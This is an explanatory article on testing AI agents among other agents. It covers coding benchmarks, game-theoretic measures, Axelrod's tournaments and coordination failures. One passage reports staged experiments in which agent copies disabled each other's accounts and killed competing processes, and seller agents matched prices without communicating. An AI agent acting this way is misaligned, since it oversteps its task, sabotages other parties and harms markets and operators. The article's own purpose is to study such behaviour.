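# Evaluating AI agents by how they behave among other agents

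## What does it mean to test an agent among other agents?

Multi-agent evaluation tests an AI agent in a setting where other agents or people also act and affect the result. Most tests of AI agents leave out other parties with aims of their own. A tester gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and checks its work. Both kinds of test take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about making decisions by interacting with an environment. Multi-agent tests also draw on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do.

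### From an agent to a score

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal over several steps. Today it is usually a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or browse the web. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as a mapping from states to actions. Each action leads to a new state and may bring a reward, a number for how good the step was. The return is the total reward over one run. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. When γ is near 0, only the immediate reward counts for much. Most settings involve chance, so researchers usually judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many runs.

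A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Language-model agents are often scored very crudely on each task, with 1 if the finished work passes a check and 0 if it fails. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), works this way. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a codebase with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. At least one of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 other tests per task check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The agent resolves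 the issue only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of issues resolved. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later versions with more reliable tasks (SWE-bench Verified) or longer and harder ones (SWE-bench Pro).

SWE-bench is a static test in the sense that it includes no other party that responds to the agent with aims of its own. The word "static" is slightly misleading, because the surroundings do respond when a coding agent runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, would call this interactive, since what the agent meets next depends partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters for judging it. But a compiler has no aims and gives the same error for the same mistake whoever makes it, whereas another agent can adapt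 strategically, as Xuan and colleagues point out.

### The same work with a second agent

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) turned this kind of coding task into a test for two agents. It paired each task, taken from SWE-bench Pro, with a second request that a different developer might plausibly make and that affects the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants it sorted in descending order. Two agents, each given one of these requests, may both rewrite the same line. Either version works alone, but the merged program may satisfy only one of the developers.

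The benchmark has 155 such pairs of requests. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious edits conflict, as in the sorting example, although a joint solution exists. In "complementary" pairs, the two halves must fit together, and they fail if, for example, one agent's function returns a list where the other agent's code needs a dictionary. The graders merge the two patches in three ways and count a success if any merged version satisfies both requests.

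On the 85 pairs of requests given to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, a single agent holding both requests succeeded on 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of the other, succeeded on 16% and 57%. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of drop the coordination gap in *CooperBench*, an earlier test with a similar design. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs with agents working in parallel, each agent's patch passed its own tests but no merged version passed both sets, so two static tests would have recorded two successes.

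The comparison favours the single agent in one respect, because it could read both requests. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each of the two agents its partner's request word for word, along with a message channel and an instruction to solve both problems together, success rose to 56% and 83%. So much of the gap seems to come from each agent not knowing what the other is trying to do. Mediratta and colleagues reply that this is normal in a large codebase, where requests arise separately and nobody can gather thousands of them before the work starts.

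In a test like this, the agent being evaluated is called the focal agent, and any other agent or person acting alongside it is a co-player. Here the co-player was another copy of the same model, a setup called self-play. Testers can also use co-players that the focal agent has never trained with, which is harder to arrange and often more informative.

Testing agents among other agents has become a practical concern because they now work alongside each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls an increase in real-world interactions between agents "imminent", as agents take on more tasks in shared codebases and markets. In one experiment, prompted by behaviour it had seen in deployment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to each convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. The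 agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a simulated market, seller agents matched each other's prices to the penny even without a private channel between them. These situations were staged, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites harm outside the laboratory from AI crawlers, programs that download web pages for training data, which knocked small code-hosting sites offline by competing for the same material.

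### Common interest, conflict and mixed motives

How much a second party changes a test depends on how its interests relate to the agent's. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) divides these relationships into three kinds.

Under pure common interest, whatever is better for one party is better for the others. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow lane both want to pass without colliding, and neither cares which side they take as long as their choices are compatible. Under pure conflict, one party's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Everything between is a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly clash. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who earn a bonus for each goal they score. They all want the team to win, but the bonus gives a player with a poor angle on the goal a reason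 to shoot instead of passing.

Mixed motives are by far the most common case in theory and probably in life. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some common interest. Yet machine learning became famous for chess, go and poker, which are games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues traced citations and found that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

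In chess, one number is enough to measure how both players did, because White's result determines Black's. With mixed motives, both parties can do well, both can do badly, or one can do well at the other's expense, so one party's result is not enough.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example of mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor separately offers two arrested accomplices the chance to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent. In the general version, each player either cooperates (keeps silent) or defects (confesses), and points replace the prison terms. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a famous computer tournament around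 1980, and they are now conventional. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so two players who reason correctly about their own interest get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

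This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formal conditions. Joint cooperation must yield more than joint defection (3 against 1) and more than cooperating with a defector (3 against 0). There must also be a reason to defect. It can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with them (5 against 3), or fear, when defecting against a defector yields more than being exploited by one (1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Finally, joint cooperation must yield more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (3 against an average of 2.5).

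Ordinary trade can have this structure. Two people who each prefer the other's cap are better off swapping, but each would do better still by keeping their own cap and getting the other's too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any market designed for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid this dilemma.

Real agents rarely face a single choice between two actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extends the definition to settings with many steps by replacing single moves with whole policies. Researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how aggressive a policy is, and treat policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. They then work out the payoffs when these policies meet and check whether the inequalities hold. Because the researchers set the thresholds, they partly decide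 what counts as "cooperation" in a complicated test.

### Four things a tester may want to know

Take two very simple agents, one that always defects and one that always cooperates, and let each play a single round against a co-player who cooperates. With the payoffs above, a tester could report any of these figures:

| What the tester measures | Agent that always defects | Agent that always cooperates |
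|---|---|---|
| Return to the agent's principal | 5 | 3 |
| Return to the co-player | 0 | 3 |
| Total welfare (most available: 6) | 5 | 6 |
| Total welfare if both players use this agent | 2 | 6 |

Measured by what it gains for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, the defector is plainly the better agent, but it leaves the co-player worse off. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains, differs little between the two agents. The defector still leaves the pair with five sixths of the most they could have had, because it mostly moves points from the co-player to its principal. The total falls to a third only when both sides use the defector. These figures also depend on the co-player. Against one that defects, the agent that always cooperates earns its principal nothing and gives the co-player 5 points, which makes it exploitable.

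Even to measure the return to the principal, a tester has to know whether the principal wants a large gain or a larger gain than the other side's. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won Axelrod's tournament with the highest average score of 15 programs. But it can never outscore its opponent in a match, and it came last when *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) ranked the same programs by matches won.

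Which of the four measures matters depends on who is evaluating the agent. A customer choosing an agent will look first at the return to the principal, somebody who has to deal with that agent will care about its effect on co-players, and whoever runs a shared service has to consider the whole group. Willis and colleagues describe many AI assistants using one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user well by sending more requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everybody. Testing any one assistant alone would reveal nothing wrong, because none of them has malfunctioned.

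The hardest of the four questions to answer is what would happen if everyone used the agent. The easy way to test this is self-play, which fills every position with copies of the agent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows why good results in self-play are ambiguous. In its game, six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target, a catastrophe may wipe out their savings. Four of the five models tested paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could not raise their own payoff. Groups of copies can therefore reach the target through a fixed habit of paying, which would serve them badly among partners who behave differently.

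Another question is whether everyone *would* use it. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tend to copy whichever peers earn more, starting from a mix of agents with selfish and public-spirited instructions. With larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish agents and low total welfare. The shared-pool game pushes the same way because, unless missing the target makes loss certain, a player who contributes less than a neighbour expects to earn more than that neighbour, whether or not the group reaches its target. When Huynh and colleagues simulated copying among models, the smallest contributor did best in a population of a single six-player group. But at moderate and high risk, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best once the population was larger and mixed at random, so the forecast depends on who meets whom as well as on the agent.

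## Are other agents not simply part of the environment?

A multi-agent test is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary test of one agent if the testers fix how every co-player behaves before the test starts. To the focal agent, a co-player is just one more thing that reacts to its actions, so the testers can write the co-players' behaviour into the rules of the environment. This is a serious objection to treating multi-agent tests as a separate kind of test, but it is less conclusive than it seems.

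### Folding the co-players in

Take a test with one focal agent and one co-player. In state s, the agent picks action a and the co-player picks action b. A transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that state s′ comes next, and R(s, a, b) is the agent's reward. The co-player's policy σ(b | s) gives the probability that it picks b in state s. To remove the co-player from the description, average both functions over everything it might do:

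T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

R′(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

The new functions contain only the agent's own action, and they define a single-agent environment in which the agent has exactly the same expected return as before. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) does the same for any number of co-players, and each test scenario in its suite is formally the smaller game that results.

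Suppose the co-player in a prisoner's dilemma tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, cooperating earns the agent 1.5 points on average and defecting earns it 3. Playing against this co-player is equivalent to choosing between two buttons with those average payoffs.

A co-player with a memory takes slightly more work, because the state must record whatever it remembers. Tit-for-tat remembers only the agent's last move, so two states are enough:

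| Agent's last move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated (or first round) | 3 | 5 |
| Defected | 0 | 1 |

An agent can solve this the way it would solve a maze. Over ten rounds, the best plan is to cooperate in the first nine and defect in the last, which scores 32 points. Even a co-player that learns during the test can be treated as part of the environment, provided the testers fix its learning rule and the state includes what it has learned so far. If the testers draw co-players at random from a population, which one the agent has met becomes a hidden fact about the environment.

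### A ranking that depends on the population

The folded environment depends on σ, which someone has to choose. For example, an evaluation might compare an agent that always defects with one that plays tit-for-tat by having each play ten rounds against each of ten co-players, eight of which always cooperate and two of which play tit-for-tat.

The defector takes 5 points a round from an unconditional cooperator, or 50 in all. Against tit-for-tat it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, which makes 14. Its average is (8 × 50 + 2 × 14) / 10 = 42.8. The tit-for-tat agent never meets a defection, so it gets 30 from everyone. Now swap the numbers, with two unconditional cooperators and eight tit-for-tat players:

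| | Always defects | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Average score among 8 cooperators and 2 tit-for-tat players | 42.8 | 30 |
| Average score among 2 cooperators and 8 tit-for-tat players | 21.2 | 30 |
| Score if everyone plays the same way | 10 | 30 |

If p is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector averages 14 + 36p, which exceeds 30 when p is above 4/9. A tester will therefore rank the defector as the better agent if unconditional cooperators fill more than 4/9 of the places, and as the worse one if they fill fewer. Both tests can be reduced to single-agent environments, but the reduction gives no reason to choose one test over the other.

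Static tests have a similar problem, because choosing different coding tasks can also change a ranking. But those tasks stay the same however many people use a coding agent, while co-players may be copies of the agent being tested or may change their behaviour in response to it.

### What drops out of the description

In the first two rows of the table, the defector and tit-for-tat face the same co-players. In the last row, everyone adopts the same agent, so each faces copies of itself. Changing the agent then also changes the environment, so there is no single folded environment in which to compare the two.

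Leibo and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and their share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its own cars. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to do well in several kinds of social situation, to cope with unfamiliar partners, and to do well when copies of one agent fill every position. They call this last requirement a universalisation test.

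The rewritten description also omits the agent's effects on others, because R′ keeps only the focal agent's reward. Among the eight cooperators and two tit-for-tat players, the defector leaves each cooperator with nothing and each tit-for-tat player with 9 points, an average of 1.8. The tit-for-tat agent leaves each of them with 30. Testers can easily recover this information by recording the co-players' returns in the same runs, but a description that treats co-players as rules of the environment doesn't identify them as parties who can gain or lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording these returns as a secondary measure, to detect harm that falls on the background population but not on the agents under test, and to see how evenly any harm or benefit is shared.

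Adaptation by other agents is harder to account for. The unconditional cooperators in the example keep cooperating after losing every round, which few people would do. If four of the eight switched to tit-for-tat after the defector's release, the defector's average would fall from 42.8 to 28.4 and it would lose its lead. A tester could account for this too, but would have to know beforehand how the co-players, or the people who build them, will respond.

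Co-players' adaptation can also help an agent. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that tit-for-tat is easy to identify and predict, so a co-player who recognises it does best by "always" cooperating. (If the last round is known, defecting in it does slightly better.) The best reply to the defector is to defect. Against co-players who made the best reply from the start, the defector would get 10 points over ten rounds, while tit-for-tat would get at least 27. A test with fixed co-players cannot show an agent's ability to change how others treat it.

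### Weighting every possible environment

If the ranking depends on the population, one response is to stop choosing and include everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of this kind. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

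π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers all environments that limit this total to at most 1 and whose probabilities a computer can calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

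Under this weighting, an agent scores higher by doing well at many tasks than by excelling at one. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Nobody can compute any agent's exact score, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

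The formula has no separate term for other agents and does not seem to need one. An environment can respond to the whole history of the agent's actions, so a co-player with a fixed, computable policy is already part of some μ. This applies the folding argument to every computable world at once.

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) objected that worlds containing other agents hardly count when worlds are weighted by program length, because other agents make a world's description longer. If a competent co-player takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding it to a game divides the game's weight by roughly 2^1000. They argue that under most ways of measuring program length, the probability of meeting another agent is almost 0, so a test built on these weights might suit agents meant for an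 uninhabited place such as Mars. It would be strange for a measure of intelligence to leave out other agents. They cite a comparison in which human children had better social skills than chimpanzees but similar skills with space, quantities and causes.

The objection is strongest for sophisticated co-players. Tit-for-tat is a very short program, so it would keep a noticeable weight, but a negotiator or a colleague would need a much longer program and would not. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also concede that the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, and that some language would make social worlds common. But finding that language would amount to specifying the desired distribution by hand.

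Legg and Hutter's measure also never scores an agent on how it fares against a co-player as capable as AIXI, their name for the best possible agent under the formula. AIXI is not computable, and the sum includes only computable environments.

### Populations made by selection

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a different weighting, which they named the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with the same preference for short programs. The probability of an environment μ with m agents is

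p(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) × 2^(−K(π₁)) × … × 2^(−K(πₘ))

Then the agents interact, and the population changes step by step:

1. Each agent collects rewards between −1 and 1, and R is its average so far.
2. It dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small enough to keep this below 1. Low earners therefore die more often.
3. A newly drawn agent takes the place of each one that dies.
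4. With a fixed probability c, a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay.

After i steps, each agent has a new probability q_i(π) of being present, and these probabilities replace the factors 2^(−K(π)) in the formula. Simpler environments still get more weight, but a co-player's weight now depends on how well it survives among other agents as well as on the length of its program. Replacing the environment from time to time stops agents from surviving through a trick that works in only one environment.

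The tester still has to choose the number of agents m, the number of steps i, the death rule and c, and the authors admit that the result is uncomputable and gives infinitely many definitions of intelligence. As a practical substitute, they suggest testing a first set of agents, keeping the best scorers as co-players for the next test, and repeating. They warn that a more intelligent agent could do worse than a less intelligent one in the early rounds. This could happen in the worked example, where selection by score among mostly unconditional cooperators would keep the defector.

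Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tried the first step of this idea. Their agents moved around maps of nine cells, collecting rewards and penalties dropped by two scripted figures called Good and Evil. A simple program that follows Good scored slightly above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three standard reinforcement learning algorithms slowly approached that score when tested alone. When six agents shared the map and competed, the three learners did no better than an agent moving at random.

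With the two best competitors removed, the learners still scored below 0.02 after 10,000 steps, so strong rivals were not the main cause of the low scores. Two of the three learners got close to 0.2 only when the researchers also removed the random mover and ran the test for 100,000 steps. The researchers' explanation is that each learner keeps a table of the situations it has met, and every extra agent multiplies the number of situations. So the test mostly measured how well an algorithm handles a large number of situations, and much of the difficulty came from a random mover, which has no aims to understand.

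### When is a test social?

Putting several agents in a test is not enough to make it a test of social skill. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives an example in which two agents each solve their own copy of a maze and each receives the average of their rewards. Each agent's score depends on how well the other does in its maze, but neither can affect what the other does.

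Their definition of social intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, with separate weights for the environments, for the agent's position in each one, and for the line-up of co-players. Anyone using the formula has to state who the other agents are. They then list properties that a social test should have:

- **Action dependency:** the agent's moves change when the testers swap its co-players. In the two mazes, they do not.
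- **Reward dependency:** the agent's reward changes with its co-players. Agents could influence one another's moves without this, but nothing would be at stake.
- **Anticipation:** predicting the others pays off. In a competitive test, the agent should be able to earn more against an opponent with some pattern to its behaviour than against a random one. In a cooperative test, two agents should earn more together than each does with a random partner.

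Other properties are practical. Rewards need upper and lower limits, different agents should get different scores, and the results should rank agents consistently, without cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ideally the test is also symmetric, so that an agent's result does not depend on its position.

Some of these properties depend on the agent as much as on the test. An agent that always defects has no action dependency in any prisoner's dilemma, because it makes the same moves whoever it meets, although its reward varies enormously. If it scores highly, that reveals more about its co-players than about its social skill. The definition would still count that score, because Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo deliberately measure performance among others rather than sociability, so an agent that enriches itself by ruining its co-players could rank as socially intelligent.

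### Axelrod's tournaments

Another way to choose a population is to let other people supply it. Axelrod did this in his computer tournaments, the first large evaluations of this kind. For the first tournament, 14 researchers submitted programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Constant mutual cooperation would earn each player 600 points per match, and constant mutual defection 200. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points, just ahead of a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi with 500.

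The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect. Nearly all of them scored about 600 against each other, so those matches could hardly separate them. According to Rapoport and colleagues, two lower-ranked entrants, Downing and Graaskamp, largely decided the order of the top eight. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 601 against Downing but only 310 against Graaskamp, and the third-place program scored 158 and 433 respectively.

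To test how much the format mattered, Rapoport and colleagues reused the original match scores in a two-stage tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 combinations. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. In a tournament among only the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last place. It had won the original tournament because of its matches against programs that did badly overall.

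Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and the entrants had seen an analysis of the first. Tit-for-tat won again, which many readers took as proof that it was a good strategy in general. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the entrants' surviving Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Since some programs make random choices, Axelrod's single tournament could easily have had another winner. The original runner-up fell to 12th place in the reruns, which used a bug-fixed version of its code.

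The code for the first tournament's entrants is lost, so nobody can check that result in the same way. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reconstructs the entrants from written descriptions. Tit-for-tat usually does not win in this reconstruction, possibly because the rebuilt programs differ from the originals.

When Knight and colleagues added between one and four programs to the original field of Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-tat still won a large share of the resulting tournaments. They conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which is hard to beat while those entrants remain the majority, and not that it is strong in general. They also ran a far larger tournament with every strategy available to them. According to Knight's 2025 blog post of the same title, the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th in it, and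 almost all of the fifteen above it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

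## Does skill at working alone predict skill at working with a partner?

Skill at working alone only partly predicts skill at working with a partner. Agents that do badly alone usually do badly with a partner too, but many agents that complete a task almost perfectly alone fail when they have to share it. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only whether one agent or several do the same work.

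### One maze, two half-maps

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on mazes that either one agent or two could solve. Each maze was a 6 × 6 grid with walls in 30% of its cells, and the best route took seven to nine steps on average. Each model did 100 runs in each of three conditions:

1. One agent sees the full map.
2. One agent sees two copies of the map. Question marks cover about half the cells in each copy, but together the copies show everything.
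3. Two copies of the model each see one of these half-maps and talk for up to 50 turns to find a route. A move counts only once both have agreed to it.

Combining two half-maps is harder than reading one full map, even for a single agent. Davidson and colleagues included a condition in which one agent combines the half-maps alone, so they could separate this difficulty from the difficulty of working with a partner.

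The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the best route and b is the distance left to the goal when the run ends. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The agents could describe the maze however they liked, so another model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. Software then tried many coordinate systems and kept the most favourable reading.

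With the full map, about half the models solved the mazes nearly perfectly. Giving one agent two half-maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, while splitting the half-maps between two agents lowered the scores of nearly all of them. Solo scores were poor predictors of which models would lose the most in pairs. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but o3 did far better than gpt-4.1-mini when each was paired with a copy of itself. In pairs, xAI's grok-3 did worse than the smaller grok-3-mini. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, tended to lose the most.

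In one failed run, two copies of grok-3 didn't notice that one was giving locations as (row, column) while the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same either way, so the agents appeared to agree until they discussed a cell such as (1, 2), which one took to be a path and the other a wall. An agent working alone can use any convention, as long as it is consistent.

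Psychologists call establishing shared meanings "grounding". In the examples that Davidson and colleagues compare, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position and asking for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Across 53 pairings, a score for grounding behaviour had a correlation of 0.69 with success. That alone does not show that grounding causes success, since a stronger model may simply be better at both. Davidson and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an experiment in which o3 wrote only the opening message and was then replaced with a copy of the weaker model. The weaker models did substantially better with this message than without it. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have passed on a complete solution.

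Who speaks first also matters. When o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. In one example where gpt-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned only the next few moves. A tester who always lets the same agent begin will miss part of how the two work together.

Some of the measured drop may come from the experiment's design. Single agents could review their route before submitting it, whereas pairs committed to each move as soon as they agreed on it. The automatic grader also graded some unusual runs incorrectly, including some where two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 split up to explore separately. In 2025, GPT-5's only failures on the 6 × 6 mazes were grading errors, and on 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 mazes it did almost as well with a copy of itself as it did alone.

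### Two features, one codebase

*CooperBench* applies the same comparison to programming. Khatua and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each, but they overlap, and in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict. The researchers also wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can coexist.

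Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a private copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. When both finish, the graders merge their changes with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. If the merge fails, a small model trained for the purpose resolves trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The graders then run the tests for both features on the merged code, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The agents may divide the work differently, since only the merged result is graded.

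Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was widest on medium-difficulty tasks. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination.

The gap in percentage points can mislead when models start from different levels. A fall from 50% to 30% and a fall from 80% to 60% are both 20 points, but the first loses 40% of the solo success rate and the second 25%. Khatua and colleagues therefore also calculate retention, which is success together divided by success alone. (They average over levels of difficulty first.)

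Letting agents message each other made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn ran into conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents used messages to settle where each would edit but often not what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the values their code would use, so their changes merged cleanly but the program failed.

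The researchers read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as though the partner were not doing it.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner had no way to check.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example when an agent ignored a direct question.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange that shows the most common cause of failure. One agent warns that the merge will fail if its partner adds a certain section header and data type. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including both.

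### Discussion without code

In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then all four voted. The facts all four agents had favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Neither programming skill nor software tools could explain a failure at this task.

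A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Anthropic also tested groups, with 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 but in only 17 to 36% with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Discussion in the weaker groups seems to have reinforced the impression given by the shared facts instead of correcting it. Human groups have the same weakness, as they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

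Solo scores were nearly useless as predictors here, because all the models were close to 100% alone.

### Are poor tools to blame?

One objection is that these tests handicap the pairs by letting them coordinate only by chat. Human programmers can also look at each other's code and keep lists of who is doing what, and someone reviews changes before merging them. If the gap disappeared with better tools, it would be weak evidence about the models themselves.

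Better tools help agents work together a great deal. CooperBench varied the tools on a sample of 50 task pairs. Two agents that could only exchange messages solved 13 pairs, a single agent solved 24, and two agents with a shared Git repository solved 28. A team in which one agent led the other, with a shared task list and a shared folder for notes and code, solved 31. That team solved only 15 without the shared folder and 20 without the task list.

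However, the result for the shared repository did not hold on the full benchmark. When CooperBench (2026) ran all the tasks with GPT-5.5, two agents with a shared repository succeeded on 51%, a single agent on 56%, and teams with a lead on 61 or 62%. In about a third of the runs with a shared repository, both agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to agents copying each other's work until only one of the two features was left.

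The software that runs the agents matters too. CooperBench (2026) compared two agents sharing a repository with one agent working alone. In OpenAI's Codex, the pair scored 56% and the single agent 51%. In another framework with the same model, the pair scored 42% and the single agent 56%. The samples were about 50 pairs, and CooperBench estimates the noise at around 7 points either way, so the pair's 5-point lead in Codex could easily be chance.

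The teams with a lead beat a single agent, partly by making one agent responsible for the whole task again. The lead writes its own feature, waits for its partner's, and then spends about two more minutes combining and testing them. The median team took 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for an agent working alone, so dividing the work saved no time.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried another remedy in *Relic*. Their agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring an up-to-date test result before anyone merges a change, and the software enforces the rules the group adopts. On 47 *CooperBench* pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, two partners without enforced rules solved 13, and two partners with enforced rules solved 28.

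In a separate experiment on larger software projects, Du and colleagues found that groups of agents completed 22% of the requirements when rules were enforced and 15% when the agents could only read them. So the tool works partly by making agents keep agreements they had already made and could look up. This fits the failures that Khatua and colleagues traced to broken promises.

Two other findings suggest that the tools are not the only cause. In Khatua and colleagues' later version of their study, pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10, so the restrictions make the work harder but not impossible. In the hidden-profile experiment, Mythos 5 did far better than other models in the same kind of discussion, so the difference must lie in the models.

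A pair's score therefore always measures the models and their tools together. Better tools can make up for weak teamwork, which may be enough for someone who only wants working software. They help less when agents from different companies meet without shared software to enforce anything. *CooperBench* predicts that lasting improvement will come from training that rewards coordination, and Stanford HAI reports that the researchers do not expect better prompting to be enough.

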